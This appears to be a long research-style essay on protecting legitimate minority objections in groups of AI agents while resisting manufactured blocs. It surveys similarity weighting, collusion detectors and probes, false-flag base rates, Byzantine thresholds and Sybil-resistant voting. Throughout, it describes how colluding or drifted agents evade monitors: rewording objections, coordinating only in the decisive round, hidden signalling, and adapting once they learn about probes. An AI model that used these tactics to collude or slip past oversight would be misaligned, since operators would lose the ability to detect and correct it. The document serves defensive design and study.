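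*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) avoids choosing a single cut-off. It considers a news feed in which someone posts many variations of one message. The method needs a measure of the distance between any two posts. For a given radius, it links every pair of posts within that distance of each other and treats posts with exactly the same links as one class. Each class gets equal weight, divided among its members. The method repeats this for all radii up to a chosen maximum and averages the results.

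Suppose this weighting is applied to written objections, with a maximum radius of 1. The bloc submits 11 near-identical statements, each 0.05 from the others, and nine other agents submit statements that are each more than 1 from every other statement. For radii below 0.05, all 20 statements are separate, so the bloc has 11/20 of the weight, or 55%. For all larger radii, the bloc is one class out of ten and has 10%. Its average weight across the radii is 0.05 × 55% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 12%. With 1,000 copies, the bloc would still have less than 14.5%.

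Berriaud and colleagues prove that such a limit exists in general and that it depends on how different the variations are, not on their number. An attacker can escape it by making the variations more different, which is easy with a language model. In a small demonstration, an attacker added 20 variations of a post to a feed of 26 posts. The weighting cut the campaign from nearly half the feed to the equivalent of a few independent posts. The method also affects honest groups, and here it reduced the weight of six similar posts by independent users.

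The method compares statements, so it gives no weight to the many agents that approve a decision without comment. It would therefore fit poorly with a trigger that depends on a share of the whole group. It seems better suited to dividing a reviewer's time among the arguments once a pause has begun.

### Evidence and entitlement

All these schemes can weaken an honest minority as well as a false one. In the group with 14 lineages of seven, a single lineage could not reach 10% even on a plain count, so weighting makes little difference to it. The effect is larger when many agents run one popular model. Suppose 30 of the 100 agents belong to one lineage and the other 70 to ten lineages of seven. If all 30 object, they have 9.3% of the weight and fail to trigger a 10% rule. That may be the right result, since 30 copies can repeat one mistake. But if their model is the only one that can detect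 a certain kind of damage, a correct warning from almost a third of the group has no effect.

The effective number is also the wrong measure for some objections, because Bara's formula estimates how much evidence a set of reports contains, not who is entitled to a say. Suppose ten companies use the same model, and each company's agent objects that the rollback would delete that company's records. The ten agents reason almost identically, so the formula would count them as 1.22 voices, even though ten separate companies would lose their records.

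A designer could deal with this by weighting claims about facts differently from claims about interests. Repeating a factual claim such as "The backup is corrupt" adds little, so the system could weight it by lineage or source. It could count a claim about an interest, such as "The rollback would delete my client's records", once per principal. An attacker would choose whichever kind was easier to multiply, so a claim about an interest should name the records at stake. Someone could then check that the records exist and belong to the objecting principal.

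## Telling collusion from honest agreement

Lineage weights would stop the nine copies in the memory example from pausing the rollback, but they wouldn't stop four recruits from other lineages, because the recruits' identities are genuine. To catch the recruits, an operator has to look for *collusion*, which here means that agents secretly coordinate their objections instead of each judging the decision on its merits.

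Honest agents also agree. Ten agents that notice the rollback would delete a week of good work will object to the same proposal, at about the same time and for similar reasons, and they may have told each other about the problem. A detector can use voting patterns, timing and contact, message content, activity inside the models, and records of where a claim came from, but honest agreement can affect all of these signals.

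### Fortytwo's support rate

A simple sign of collusion is that two agents support each other unusually often. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network that uses this sign. Its nodes run AI models that answer the same question and then rank each other's answers. For each pair of nodes *i* and *j*, the system calculates a support rate:

c_ij = (rounds in which *i* ranked *j* in the top half) / (rounds in which both took part)

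If *N* nodes rank at random, this rate averages N / (2(N − 1)), which is slightly over half because nodes can't rank themselves. The system tolerates rates up to a limit τ, typically 1.2 times that average. Above the limit, it reduces the weight exponentially:

adjusted weight = w_j × exp(−λ × max(0, c_ij − τ))

Here w_j is node *j*'s ordinary reputation weight, and λ sets how harsh the penalty is, typically between 10 and 20. With 35 nodes, the expected rate is 0.515 and the limit is 0.618, which gives these results:

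| Support rate | Weight kept, λ = 10 | Weight kept, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 72% | 52% |
| 0.70 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 6% | 0.4% |

The comparison wrongly assumes that honest nodes rank at random. Suppose ten honest nodes prefer and write short answers, and rank each other in the top half 90% of the time. Even with the milder penalty, they lose 94% of their weight in those pairings, although they have never exchanged a message. A node can also be penalized simply for being good at the task. If honest nodes rank its answers in the top half 80% of the time, it loses 84% of its weight.

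The same thing would happen if an operator applied the formula to objections. If the support rate is the share of agent *i*'s objections that agent *j* joins, and each agent objects to 10% of proposals, independent agents would have a support rate of 10%, so the limit would be 12%. Two honest agents from different model families, with the latent correlation of 0.60 that Li and Hai found, would have a support rate of about 39% and keep 7% of their weight.

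When there are few records, two nodes can also exceed the limit by chance. After ten shared rounds, about one in five pairs of nodes that ranked at random would exceed it.

Colluders can stay below the detection threshold. A bloc that behaves normally for 99 rounds and coordinates in one raises its support rate by about 0.01 at most, but that round may be the only one that matters for a dissent protection. Researchers have done little work on this kind of delayed attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks building up across several sessions.

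In Larin and colleagues' simulations, running several colluding nodes is never profitable if λ is above 10 and the entrance tests cost far more than running the nodes. But their revenue formula leaves out the tolerance, so it penalises even the support expected by chance. Two nodes that ranked each other at random would still lose over 99% of their revenue. The simulations therefore probably overstate how well the rule deters collusion.

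### Timing and contact

The four busiest accounts on Moltbook acted almost in unison. Honest agents can be just as synchronised if the same notification triggers them all, and colluders can add random delays. Close timing is therefore a reason to investigate a group, but irregular timing is only weak evidence that its members aren't colluding.

Fortytwo also adjusts for unusual turnout. When twice the normal number of nodes take part in a round, that round has only a quarter to a half of its usual effect on the nodes' reputations. This would reduce the effect of a sudden influx of new accounts like the one in Dee Valley. But important decisions also attract more honest voters than routine ones, so the rule could discount honest turnout too.

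Records of who contacted whom are more informative, especially if the operator can read the messages. *Colosseum* (2026) tested this with agents running GPT-5.4-Mini, some of which were told to collude over a private channel. In half of the runs, a monitor using the same model read the channel and posted any plotting it found to a board that all the agents could see. Across 40 pairs of runs, the colluders' average advantage was 3.799 without the monitor and 0.417 with it. The size of the reduction is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.1. The test also combined detection with public exposure, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

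The monitor needs access to the channel the agents use, and in the Hugging Face incident they used one that OpenAI had never intended to exist. It also has to examine several agents together. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites work by Makins and colleagues in which attackers split a task between several copies of a model. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. A record of lineages and principals can therefore help detect collusion even if the operator never uses it to weight votes.

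Contact between agents before they object to a proposal is, by itself, weak evidence of collusion. An agent that finds a serious flaw in the proposal should tell the others, and a rule that treated every message before an objection as collusion would punish it for doing so.

### What agents say before a vote

Mohsin and Rahman measured how much a monitor can learn from public discussion. They ran 2,500 simulated committee meetings, in which three to eight agents running Qwen3-14B debated for four rounds and then chose between two options. In 1,000 meetings, some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the option the evidence did not support. When there were two or more of these agents, they also had a private channel.

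In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so the transcript contained no such argument to detect. Even a classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of the attempts, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other meetings. Two language models that read the discussion caught 10% and 25%.

A rule that flagged any meeting with a vote for the target separated successful collusion from the other meetings almost perfectly, because agents who weren't colluding rarely voted that way. The rule would be useless for a dissent protection, because honest objectors and a manufactured bloc vote the same way.

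### Why two identical reports can mean different things

A monitor could instead compare the objectors' reasons and treat objectors who give identical reasons as copies. Bara proves that no such method can always be right. Suppose two agents report that the backup is corrupt. Before they report, the chance that it is corrupt is 50%, and each agent's report is right 70% of the time.

1. If the second agent merely copied the first, its report adds nothing. The chance that the backup is corrupt is 0.70, the same as after one report.
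2. If the agents checked independently and the backup is corrupt, both will say so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
3. If they checked independently and the backup is sound, both will wrongly call it corrupt with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
4. Both states of the backup were equally likely at the start, so after two independent reports the chance that it is corrupt is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

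In both cases the monitor receives the same two reports. A method that uses only the reports has to give the same answer each time, but the right answers are 0.70 and 0.845. Its answer will therefore be wrong by at least 0.072, half the gap, in one of the two cases. Choosing the number at random doesn't reduce this error on average.

The argument holds for any accuracy between 50% and 100%. It assumes that the monitor knows how accurate the agents are, which a real monitor might not. The monitor can't distinguish collusion from honest agreement by reading the reports more carefully, because they don't show how the second agent arrived at its report. Similar wording can still be a useful hint when copies usually sound alike.

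### Changing the wording and changing the source

Bara then tested how good a hint it is, using the invented company memos from his earlier experiment. For each of 200 companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four separate memos. A program replaced the explanation in each report with standard text, worded similarly in some sets and differently in others, and left the revenue estimate unchanged. A common clustering method converted the explanations into vectors and grouped those that were close together. Ideally, it would find one group when the reports shared a memo and four when they didn't.

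Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.425, while changing the true number of memos from one to four altered it by only 0.040, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With a similarity threshold chosen to balance performance across the sets, the method wrongly merged 62% of pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. No other threshold brought the worse of these two error rates below 85%.

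The test was deliberately artificial, because Bara's program set the wording independently of the source. In ordinary use, copies probably sound more alike than independent agents. But a bloc with access to a language model can rewrite one objection in 11 styles, which is close to what the program did. Conversely, when honest agents have to fill in the same objection form, their reasons will look copied.

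A complete and truthful record of what each agent read would show whether two agents used separate sources. Such a record could expose confidential sources, so Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that would show the sources were separate without naming them. He leaves the design of such a system as an open problem.

### Looking inside the models

Agents have less control over the numbers their models compute than over the words they write. Researchers can record these numbers, called activations, and train a small classifier, or *probe*, to recognise patterns in them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to groups. A probe scores each agent, and a second step combines the scores to estimate whether any subgroup is colluding. How the scores are combined matters because the operator doesn't know how many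 colluders there are, and an average over the whole group can hide two agents with suspicious scores.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions covering 50 scenarios in 17 fields. They then tested the probes, without further training, on different tasks and on blackjack games in which colluders counted cards and passed information through hidden signals in their public behaviour. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

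On blackjack, the best method for detecting collusion in each of four open-weight models scored 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of that type of signalling. When Claude Sonnet was instead given a few examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

In these tests, the colluders had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes in other researchers' environments, where collusion had emerged without instructions, but the probes' ability to detect it carried over only partially. In one of these environments, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that could read activations would be especially valuable.

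### The instruction or the decision

Mohsin and Rahman suggest this is because every colluder in earlier tests was told to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction with a note saying the agent had decided to refuse, and these agents did refuse.

A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish the colluders from these refusers any better than chance (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents that were coordinating for an honest purpose.

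A new probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, separated the two groups perfectly. It caught 86% of attempted collusion and wrongly flagged 1% of the other meetings. But it was mostly detecting the instruction and the note about refusing. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of the fall may have occurred because the shortened text was unlike anything in the probe's training data.

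The agents' decisions were partly detectable. In another version, all the special agents received the same instruction and chose for themselves whether to follow it. A probe trained on those choices still reached 0.73 with the instruction removed. Used as a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts, again with 1% false alarms.

In the test most relevant to groups containing drifted agents, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights instead of instructing them to collude. Their probes picked out those agents with an AUROC of 0.995, which suggests that probes could find agents whose weights have drifted towards collusion. However, the probes may have been detecting some other trace of the extra training, and a group may contain many agents that had extra training for harmless reasons.

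Probes are also hard to use across companies, because only someone who runs a model can read its activations. Companies with agents in the same group would have to give each other's monitors access or trust each other's results. Colluders can also react to monitoring. According to Rose and colleagues, when Das and colleagues told colluding agents about the probes, the probes still ranked them as more suspicious than honest agents, but many of their scores fell below the fixed alarm threshold.

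A collusion probe should also find nothing when copies object together because of a shared mistake, since they haven't decided to collude. Identity weighting handles that case better, so a probe can't replace it.

### Sixty-seven flags, 18 of them right

When manufactured blocs are rare, most of the blocs a detector flags can be honest, even if its error rates are low. Suppose agents form 1,000 blocs of objectors, and 2% of them are manufactured. A detector that catches 90% of the manufactured blocs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would flag 18 manufactured blocs and 49 honest ones.

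| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged blocs (27%) are manufactured, so discarding every flagged objection would silence 49 honest minorities to stop 18 false ones. The flag is still informative, because a flagged bloc has a 27% chance of being manufactured, compared with 2% for all blocs and about 0.2% for unflagged ones.

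Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. If the detector caught all 20 manufactured blocs, 29% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 18 but wrongly flagged only 1% of honest blocs, 65% of its flags would be correct. The probe trained on agents' own choices detects 45% of manufactured blocs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, so it would flag about 19 blocs, nine of them manufactured.

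A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 67 flagged blocs to about 19, of which 16 would be manufactured, but only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A voting-pattern test and a text-similarity test would probably both flag ten honest agents with the same values.

These error rates might also not hold after deployment. Mohsin and Rahman set an alarm threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms, and found that the rate did not hold when the agents' prompts were worded differently. Flags are more reliable where attacks are more common. If 20% of blocs were manufactured, 82% of the flags in this example would be right.

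### Agents watching each other

Le Mercier and colleagues advise against asking the agents themselves to look out for colluders, which a designer without a good detector might try. They tested this in their chess experiment, first by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that powered the players, to read complete discussions and identify imposters. It missed 61% of them, mainly because it assumed that an agent arguing sensibly for a plausible move was honest. About 30% of its accusations were false.

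The players were then warned that one of them might be an imposter. In other games, the players saw a separate detector's suspicion scores before voting, or the detector expelled any agent it judged more likely than not to be an imposter, without telling the others. The table gives the median value of each team's final position, in hundredths of a pawn.

| Defence | No imposter | Refined imposter |
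|---|---|---|
| None | +198 | −284.5 |
| Warning to the players | +46.5 | +145 |
| Detector's scores shown to the players | +93 | +30.5 |
| Warning and scores | +33 | +31.5 |
| Silent expulsion | not among the main tests | +262 |

When there was no imposter, the warning alone worsened the team's play by about a pawn and a half. Players treated a possible imposter as a certain one and accused honest teammates, sometimes even themselves. They also wrote 57% more reasoning text. Showing players the detector's scores made correct dissenters more likely to give way in most types of game.

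The warning did help when an imposter was present, so the case against it depends partly on how common imposters are. The warning's other drawback is that an imposter in the discussion can see why the others suspect it and change its approach.

The separate detector was a small, three-billion-parameter language model. It flagged the refined imposter on only 34% of its turns, but one flag was enough to expel an agent for the rest of the game. It expelled the imposter in 89% of games, after seven team decisions on average, and expelled one honest agent in all the games combined. The team's final position was about as good as it would have been without an imposter.

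Detectors of this kind need frequent updating. A simple classifier based on pairs of words scored 0.99 on early imposters but 0.02 on those that had adapted to evade it, where 1 means it catches every imposter and makes no false accusations. Le Mercier and colleagues designed their own detector to adjust quickly, and its score rose by an average of 0.19 after one update on 20 labelled examples of a new strategy.

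### What a flag should cause

Since most flags may be wrong, it is safer to respond to one by reviewing the objection more closely. The bloc keeps its right to object, the pause stays in place, and the reviewer learns what caused the flag. The reviewer can then ask for the evidence behind the objection, or have an agent that has had no contact with the group check the claim from scratch. If the objectors say the backup is corrupt, for example, testing the backup will settle more than investigating the objectors.

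Another reason to keep the objection is that colluding agents, like copies, can be right. A drifted agent might recruit others to stop a rollback for bad reasons when the backup really is corrupt. A system that discarded their objection would then restore the corrupt memory. Automatic removal would also give whoever controls the detector the power to discard objections, a power Tsagas criticised in the Dee Valley ruling. Closer reviews also produce the labelled examples needed to update the detector for new tactics.

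Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a detector automatically expel the agent, veto its proposal or escalate to a human, instead of reporting suspicion scores to the group. In their tests, silent expulsion worked far better than showing the players the scores, and it gave the imposter no feedback to learn from. Automatic action is also faster than human review. One agent in the Hugging Face incident allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before it acted, too little time for a human review. If colluding agents can recruit dozens of others within an hour, a two-hour review may come too late to prevent the damage.

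Every game in the main chess tests of expulsion included an imposter, so the results don't show how much expulsion would harm an honest group. The detector wrongly expelled one player in 20 games with three honest players each, a rate of about 1.7% per honest player. If that rate also applied to games without an imposter, and only 2% of 1,000 games had one, the detector would expel about 18 imposters and 66 honest agents. One wrongful expulsion is too few to estimate the rate reliably, so an operator would need to measure it on honest groups before using expulsion.

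One compromise is to restrict what suspected agents can do without removing their right to object. When a detector flags a fast-moving bloc, the system could immediately suspend its members' ability to message other agents, start copies or use powerful tools. Their existing objections would stay on the record until a human had reviewed them. This would stop the bloc from recruiting while still letting an honest minority pause the rollback. It would not help when the pause itself causes harm, for example when the last clean backup expires in an hour.

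## Byzantine-fault-tolerant thresholds for objections

Since any detector will miss some blocs, a designer can also assume that a certain number of agents are bad and set the trigger threshold too high for them to reach alone. Computer scientists have studied similar problems since about 1980, in groups of computers that must keep working correctly while some are broken or under an attacker's control. They call a fault *Byzantine* if the faulty member may behave in any way, including lying, staying silent or coordinating with others. The theory doesn't depend on why a member misbehaves, so it covers drifted agents, their copies and the agents they recruit.

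Protocols for such groups aim for *safety*, meaning that the group adopts nothing wrong, and *liveness*, meaning that legitimate decisions still get made. A bloc that stalls a rollback of the shared memory is attacking liveness.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one fault

Let *n* be the number of members and *f* the largest number of faulty members the group should withstand. The standard result is that *n* must be at least 3f + 1. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why for a service that runs on several computers, connected by a network with unpredictable delays:

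1. Up to f members may never answer, so the group must be able to act on n − f answers.
2. The members that haven't answered may be honest but slow, so f of the answers may still come from faulty members.
3. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which must outnumber the f faulty ones. So n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

A group of three agents can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose agents A, B and C must choose which backup to restore. A prefers Monday's, B prefers Tuesday's, and C is faulty. The group has to be able to act on two votes, because C might never vote. C sends A a vote for Monday's backup and sends B a vote for Tuesday's. Each honest agent now sees two votes for its own choice, so they restore different backups. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, give this kind of split as the reason smaller groups fail.

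Larger groups prevent the split by requiring a *quorum*, the number of members whose agreement a protocol needs before it acts. When n is exactly 3f + 1, the quorum is 2f + 1. Any two quorums then have at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members in common. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest member won't support two conflicting decisions. In a group of 100 agents, f is 33, the quorum is 67, and any two quorums share at least 34 agents.

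This arithmetic gives large minorities a veto. If a decision needs 67 approvals out of 100, any 34 agents can block it by withholding theirs, but 33 can't.

Castro and Liskov's protocol guarantees that the honest computers carry out the same requests in the same order, but it doesn't prevent harmful requests from permitted users. A user with permission to write to a shared file can still fill it with garbage. If the protocol managed the agents' shared memory, every honest computer would store the same notes, including the false ones.

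### Complaints against a leader

The procedure for replacing a leader is the part of Castro and Liskov's protocol most like a protection for dissent. One computer, the leader, puts incoming requests in order. Each of the other computers starts a timer when it receives a request, and sends a complaint to the whole group if the timer runs out before it has carried out the request. Replacing the leader requires complaints from at least f + 1 computers, where f is the maximum number that can be faulty. Faulty computers therefore can't remove a working leader unless at least one honest computer also sends a complaint.

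A member that receives f + 1 complaints from others also adds its own, even if its timer is still running. The new leader takes over once it has received 2f complaints from other members, which together with its own make a quorum of 2f + 1. In a group of 100, 34 complaints are enough to bring in the remaining honest members, and 67 complete the change.

Faulty members have one other way to cause disruption, which is to force their own replacement as leader by sending bad messages or none at all. Leadership rotates in a fixed order, so at most f faulty leaders can follow one another, but in a group of 100 that could still mean 33 failed leaders in a row. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) points out that such a run would cause especially long delays for AI agents, because language models take a long time to produce each answer.

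### A threshold between two groups

Applying the complaint rule to dissent protections is an inference, not a published result. Let *t* be the trigger threshold, f the largest group of deviant agents that the designer wants to withstand, and *h* the smallest honest group worth protecting. The threshold has to satisfy

f < t ≤ h

The threshold t must be larger than f, so that the deviant agents can't trigger the protection alone, and no larger than h, so that the honest group can trigger it.

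In the memory example, a threshold of 10 withstands up to 9 deviant agents. A designer who expects up to 12 must raise the threshold to at least 13, and honest groups of 10 to 12 then lose their protection.

No threshold works when the protected group is no larger than the number of deviant agents the designer expects. Suppose the designer expects up to 12 deviant agents but wants to protect the eight agents that look after the backups. The 12 can meet any threshold that the eight can meet. In such cases, the designer has to reduce the number of deviant agents, for example by restricting who can start copies, or stop relying on a count alone.

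In a group of 100, the classical protocols withstand up to 33 faulty agents. An objection threshold that withstood as many would have to be 34, which most small minorities could not reach. A rule that protects groups of ten or 20 therefore has to assume far fewer than 33 bad agents.

The designer should also count only the honest agents that will still object at the vote, because dissenters often give way to the majority, as they did in Le Mercier and colleagues' chess games.

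### One honest objector can be wrong

A threshold of f + 1 guarantees that at least one objector is honest, but not that the objection is correct. Suppose 12 drifted agents object to every rollback, the threshold is 13, and each of the other 88 agents mistakenly objects to 5% of sound rollbacks. If the 88 make their mistakes independently, about 99% of sound rollbacks will draw at least one objection from them, which is enough to meet the threshold.

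The threshold must therefore allow for honest mistakes as well as deviant agents. In this example, a threshold of 23 would reduce false triggers to about 0.4% of sound rollbacks, but an honest minority would need 23 objectors whenever the drifted agents weren't objecting too. If the honest agents tended to make the same mistakes, the threshold would have to be even higher.

Castro and Liskov's protocol can work with f + 1 complaints because each computer can observe that a request is late. A needless complaint also does limited harm, since another leader takes over and the request still goes through. An objection to a rollback, however, is a judgement, and the pause it causes leaves the bad notes in use.

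Hostile agents can also exploit other parts of a voting rule while staying within the fault limit. Xu and Ounis found an example in their own protocol, where agents judge whether evidence supports a claim. Five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". Two hostile agents then voted "support", tying the vote at five each. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the position that most honest agents had rejected. Xu and Ounis fixed this with four lines of code that require a lead of at least one vote. The fix lowered the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage points. Designers of dissent protections should likewise check what happens in a tie, or when a percentage threshold doesn't come to a whole number of agents.

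### Thirty agents on three models

All these calculations assume that members fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that each computer run different software and have its own administrator and password, so that one bug or stolen password can't affect them all.

Copies of the same model can fail together, which breaks this assumption. A group of 30 agents should tolerate nine faults, because tolerating nine requires 3 × 9 + 1 = 28 agents. But if the agents are split evenly across three models, one bad model produces ten faulty agents. Adding more copies doesn't help. A group of 300 tolerates 99 faults, but if it is split evenly across the same three models, one bad model produces 100.

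A designer could give one vote to each lineage instead of each agent. With only three lineages, the system couldn't tolerate even one bad lineage, however many agents the three contain.

| Number of lineages | Bad lineages tolerated | Lineages that must object to trigger a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |

Using more models isn't enough if each agent still has its own vote. If 30 agents are spread as evenly as possible across seven models, two lineages have five agents each and five have four. If both of the larger lineages become faulty, that makes ten faulty agents, again one more than the group can tolerate. With one vote per lineage, the group would tolerate the same two failures.

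This method needs a reliable test of lineage and a rule for lineages whose members disagree. Suppose one of ten copies objects because it has read a note that the others haven't. If a lineage objects only when most of its members do, the system ignores that copy. If one member is enough, a drifted agent can object on behalf of nine sound ones. Under either rule, a group that requires objections from two lineages can't protect a minority that belongs entirely to one.

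Agents from different lineages can also fail together if they all read the same false note. To count as independent, the lineages would need at least separate memories, and preferably separate operators and passwords.

Even separately built systems can share faults. Engineers sometimes have different teams write their own versions of a program, so that one bug affects less than a third of the computers. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about Castro and Liskov's protocol, warns that this is difficult and not always effective, because developers tend to make similar mistakes. Language models also tend to make similar mistakes. A panel of nine independent members could tolerate two faults, but the nine models on Kohli's panel were sometimes all wrong at once.

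### Voting with fake members

Castro and Liskov's protocol uses a fixed list of members that know each other's cryptographic keys. It doesn't deal with an attacker who can register new members. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) studies votes in which a known share of the voters, σ, are Sybils, meaning fake or duplicate identities.

A voting rule is safe if Sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. It is live if the genuine voters can change the status quo even when every Sybil opposes them.

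Their rule for a single proposal is to require more than the usual majority. In the worst case for safety, all the Sybils support the proposal. To make sure that most genuine voters support it too, the rule must require more than

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2

of all votes. In the worst case for liveness, all the Sybils oppose the proposal, so it can receive at most 1 − σ of the votes. The genuine voters can pass it only if 1 − σ is greater than 1/2 + σ/2, which means that σ must be below one third. For 100 voters who all take part, the rule works out as follows:

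| Sybils among 100 voters | Votes needed | Share of genuine voters needed if all Sybils oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 51% |
| 10 | 56 | 62% |
| 20 | 61 | 76% |
| 30 | 66 | 94% |
| 33 | 67 | 100% |
| 34 | 68 | impossible |

With 34 Sybils, the 66 genuine voters can't reach 68 votes even if they all agree, so the Sybils can veto any change.

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proves that no other voting rule can avoid this limit. For example, in a group of three honest voters and two Sybils, if all the honest voters want a change and both Sybils oppose it, the vote is three to two, and a live rule must pass the change. But the vote is also three to two if the Sybils and one honest voter want the change and the other two honest voters oppose it, and a safe rule must then reject it. The outcome depends only on the votes, so the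 rule can't be both live and safe.

In an example from Meir and colleagues, the same five voters use a rule that requires more than 90% of the votes. The two Sybils can then block a change that every honest voter wants. Outvoting them would take 19 honest voters.

Abstention makes the limit stricter. If μ is the share of all voters who are honest but don't vote, a rule can be both safe and live only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. With 10% Sybils (σ = 0.1), fewer than 35% of the voters can be honest abstainers. If the honest voters who take part are a random sample of all honest voters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, and the limit on honest abstainers rises to 70%. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are honest but don't vote. In the worst case, no rule could be both safe and live, even without Sybils. If the abstentions were random, a rule could tolerate up to 13 Sybils.

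### When the status quo is the problem

The rule favours the status quo, which helps when Sybils want to push through a harmful change but also makes it easier for them to block a repair. In the memory example, the status quo is the corrupted memory, which the bloc wants to keep. If 20 of the 100 agents are Sybils and all oppose the rollback, it would need support from 51 of the 80 genuine agents (64%) under an ordinary majority vote, and from 61 (76%) under the Sybil-resistant rule.

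A rule that protects dissent adds to this advantage. Under the Sybil-resistant rule, Sybils need a third of the votes to block a decision that all the genuine voters support. If objections from 10% of the agents can pause that decision, Sybils can delay it once they make up a tenth of the agents.

The designer also has to estimate how many Sybils there are. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles. An operator of AI agents could check a sample's ownership records and model weights instead. If the estimate is too low, the rule is no longer safe. Suppose the operator of 100 agents expects ten Sybils and requires 56 votes, but there are 20. The Sybils can pass a proposal with support from only 36 of the 80 genuine agents.

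### Reaching agreement on a number

The classical results also assume that honest members follow the protocol exactly, which language models may not do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a game. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents proposed a number and gave a reason, read everyone else's proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The honest agents succeeded if they all had the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent benefited from the group choosing one number over another.

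Even without hostile agents, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4%, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of games when its prompt didn't mention that hostile agents might be present, and 59.1% when it did. Le Mercier and colleagues' warning similarly weakened teams with no imposter.

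Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games with each number. Even one hostile agent made success far less likely. Most failed games ran out of time, and the group rarely settled on a wrong result. The stopping rule may have contributed to the timeouts, because with three or four hostile agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, and the game could continue if one of them didn't.

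Both models are small by 2026 standards and come from the same family. The hostile agents used only one strategy and couldn't send different messages to different agents, so a real attacker would have more options. Still, the hostile agents mostly caused delay, which is all a bloc opposing a rollback needs.

A dissent protection can avoid part of this problem by using ordinary software to record and count the objections. The models would then only have to decide whether to object, and wouldn't have to agree that the vote was over.

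### The claim of 85.7% faulty agents

Other tests seem to show that groups of language models can work even when far more than a third of their members are faulty. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that their method, CP-WBFT, works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. It gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent adopts a more confident neighbour's answer, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

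Zheng and colleagues measured each agent's confidence either by asking it for a number between 0 and 1 or by using a probe to estimate it from the agent's internal activations. With the probe, and when every agent could communicate with every other, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.29% to 100% on both maths and safety questions. With stated confidence, it rose from 70% to 90% on maths but only from about 26% to 30% on safety.

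The experiment was much easier than the 85.7% figure suggests. Each test used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong. The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini. In the probe version, the initial 14.29% is one agent in seven, the result expected if the strong agent was always right and the six weak ones were always wrong. The results therefore show that the probe could pick out a competent agent among less competent ones, which is much easier than resisting six agents that coordinate their lies.

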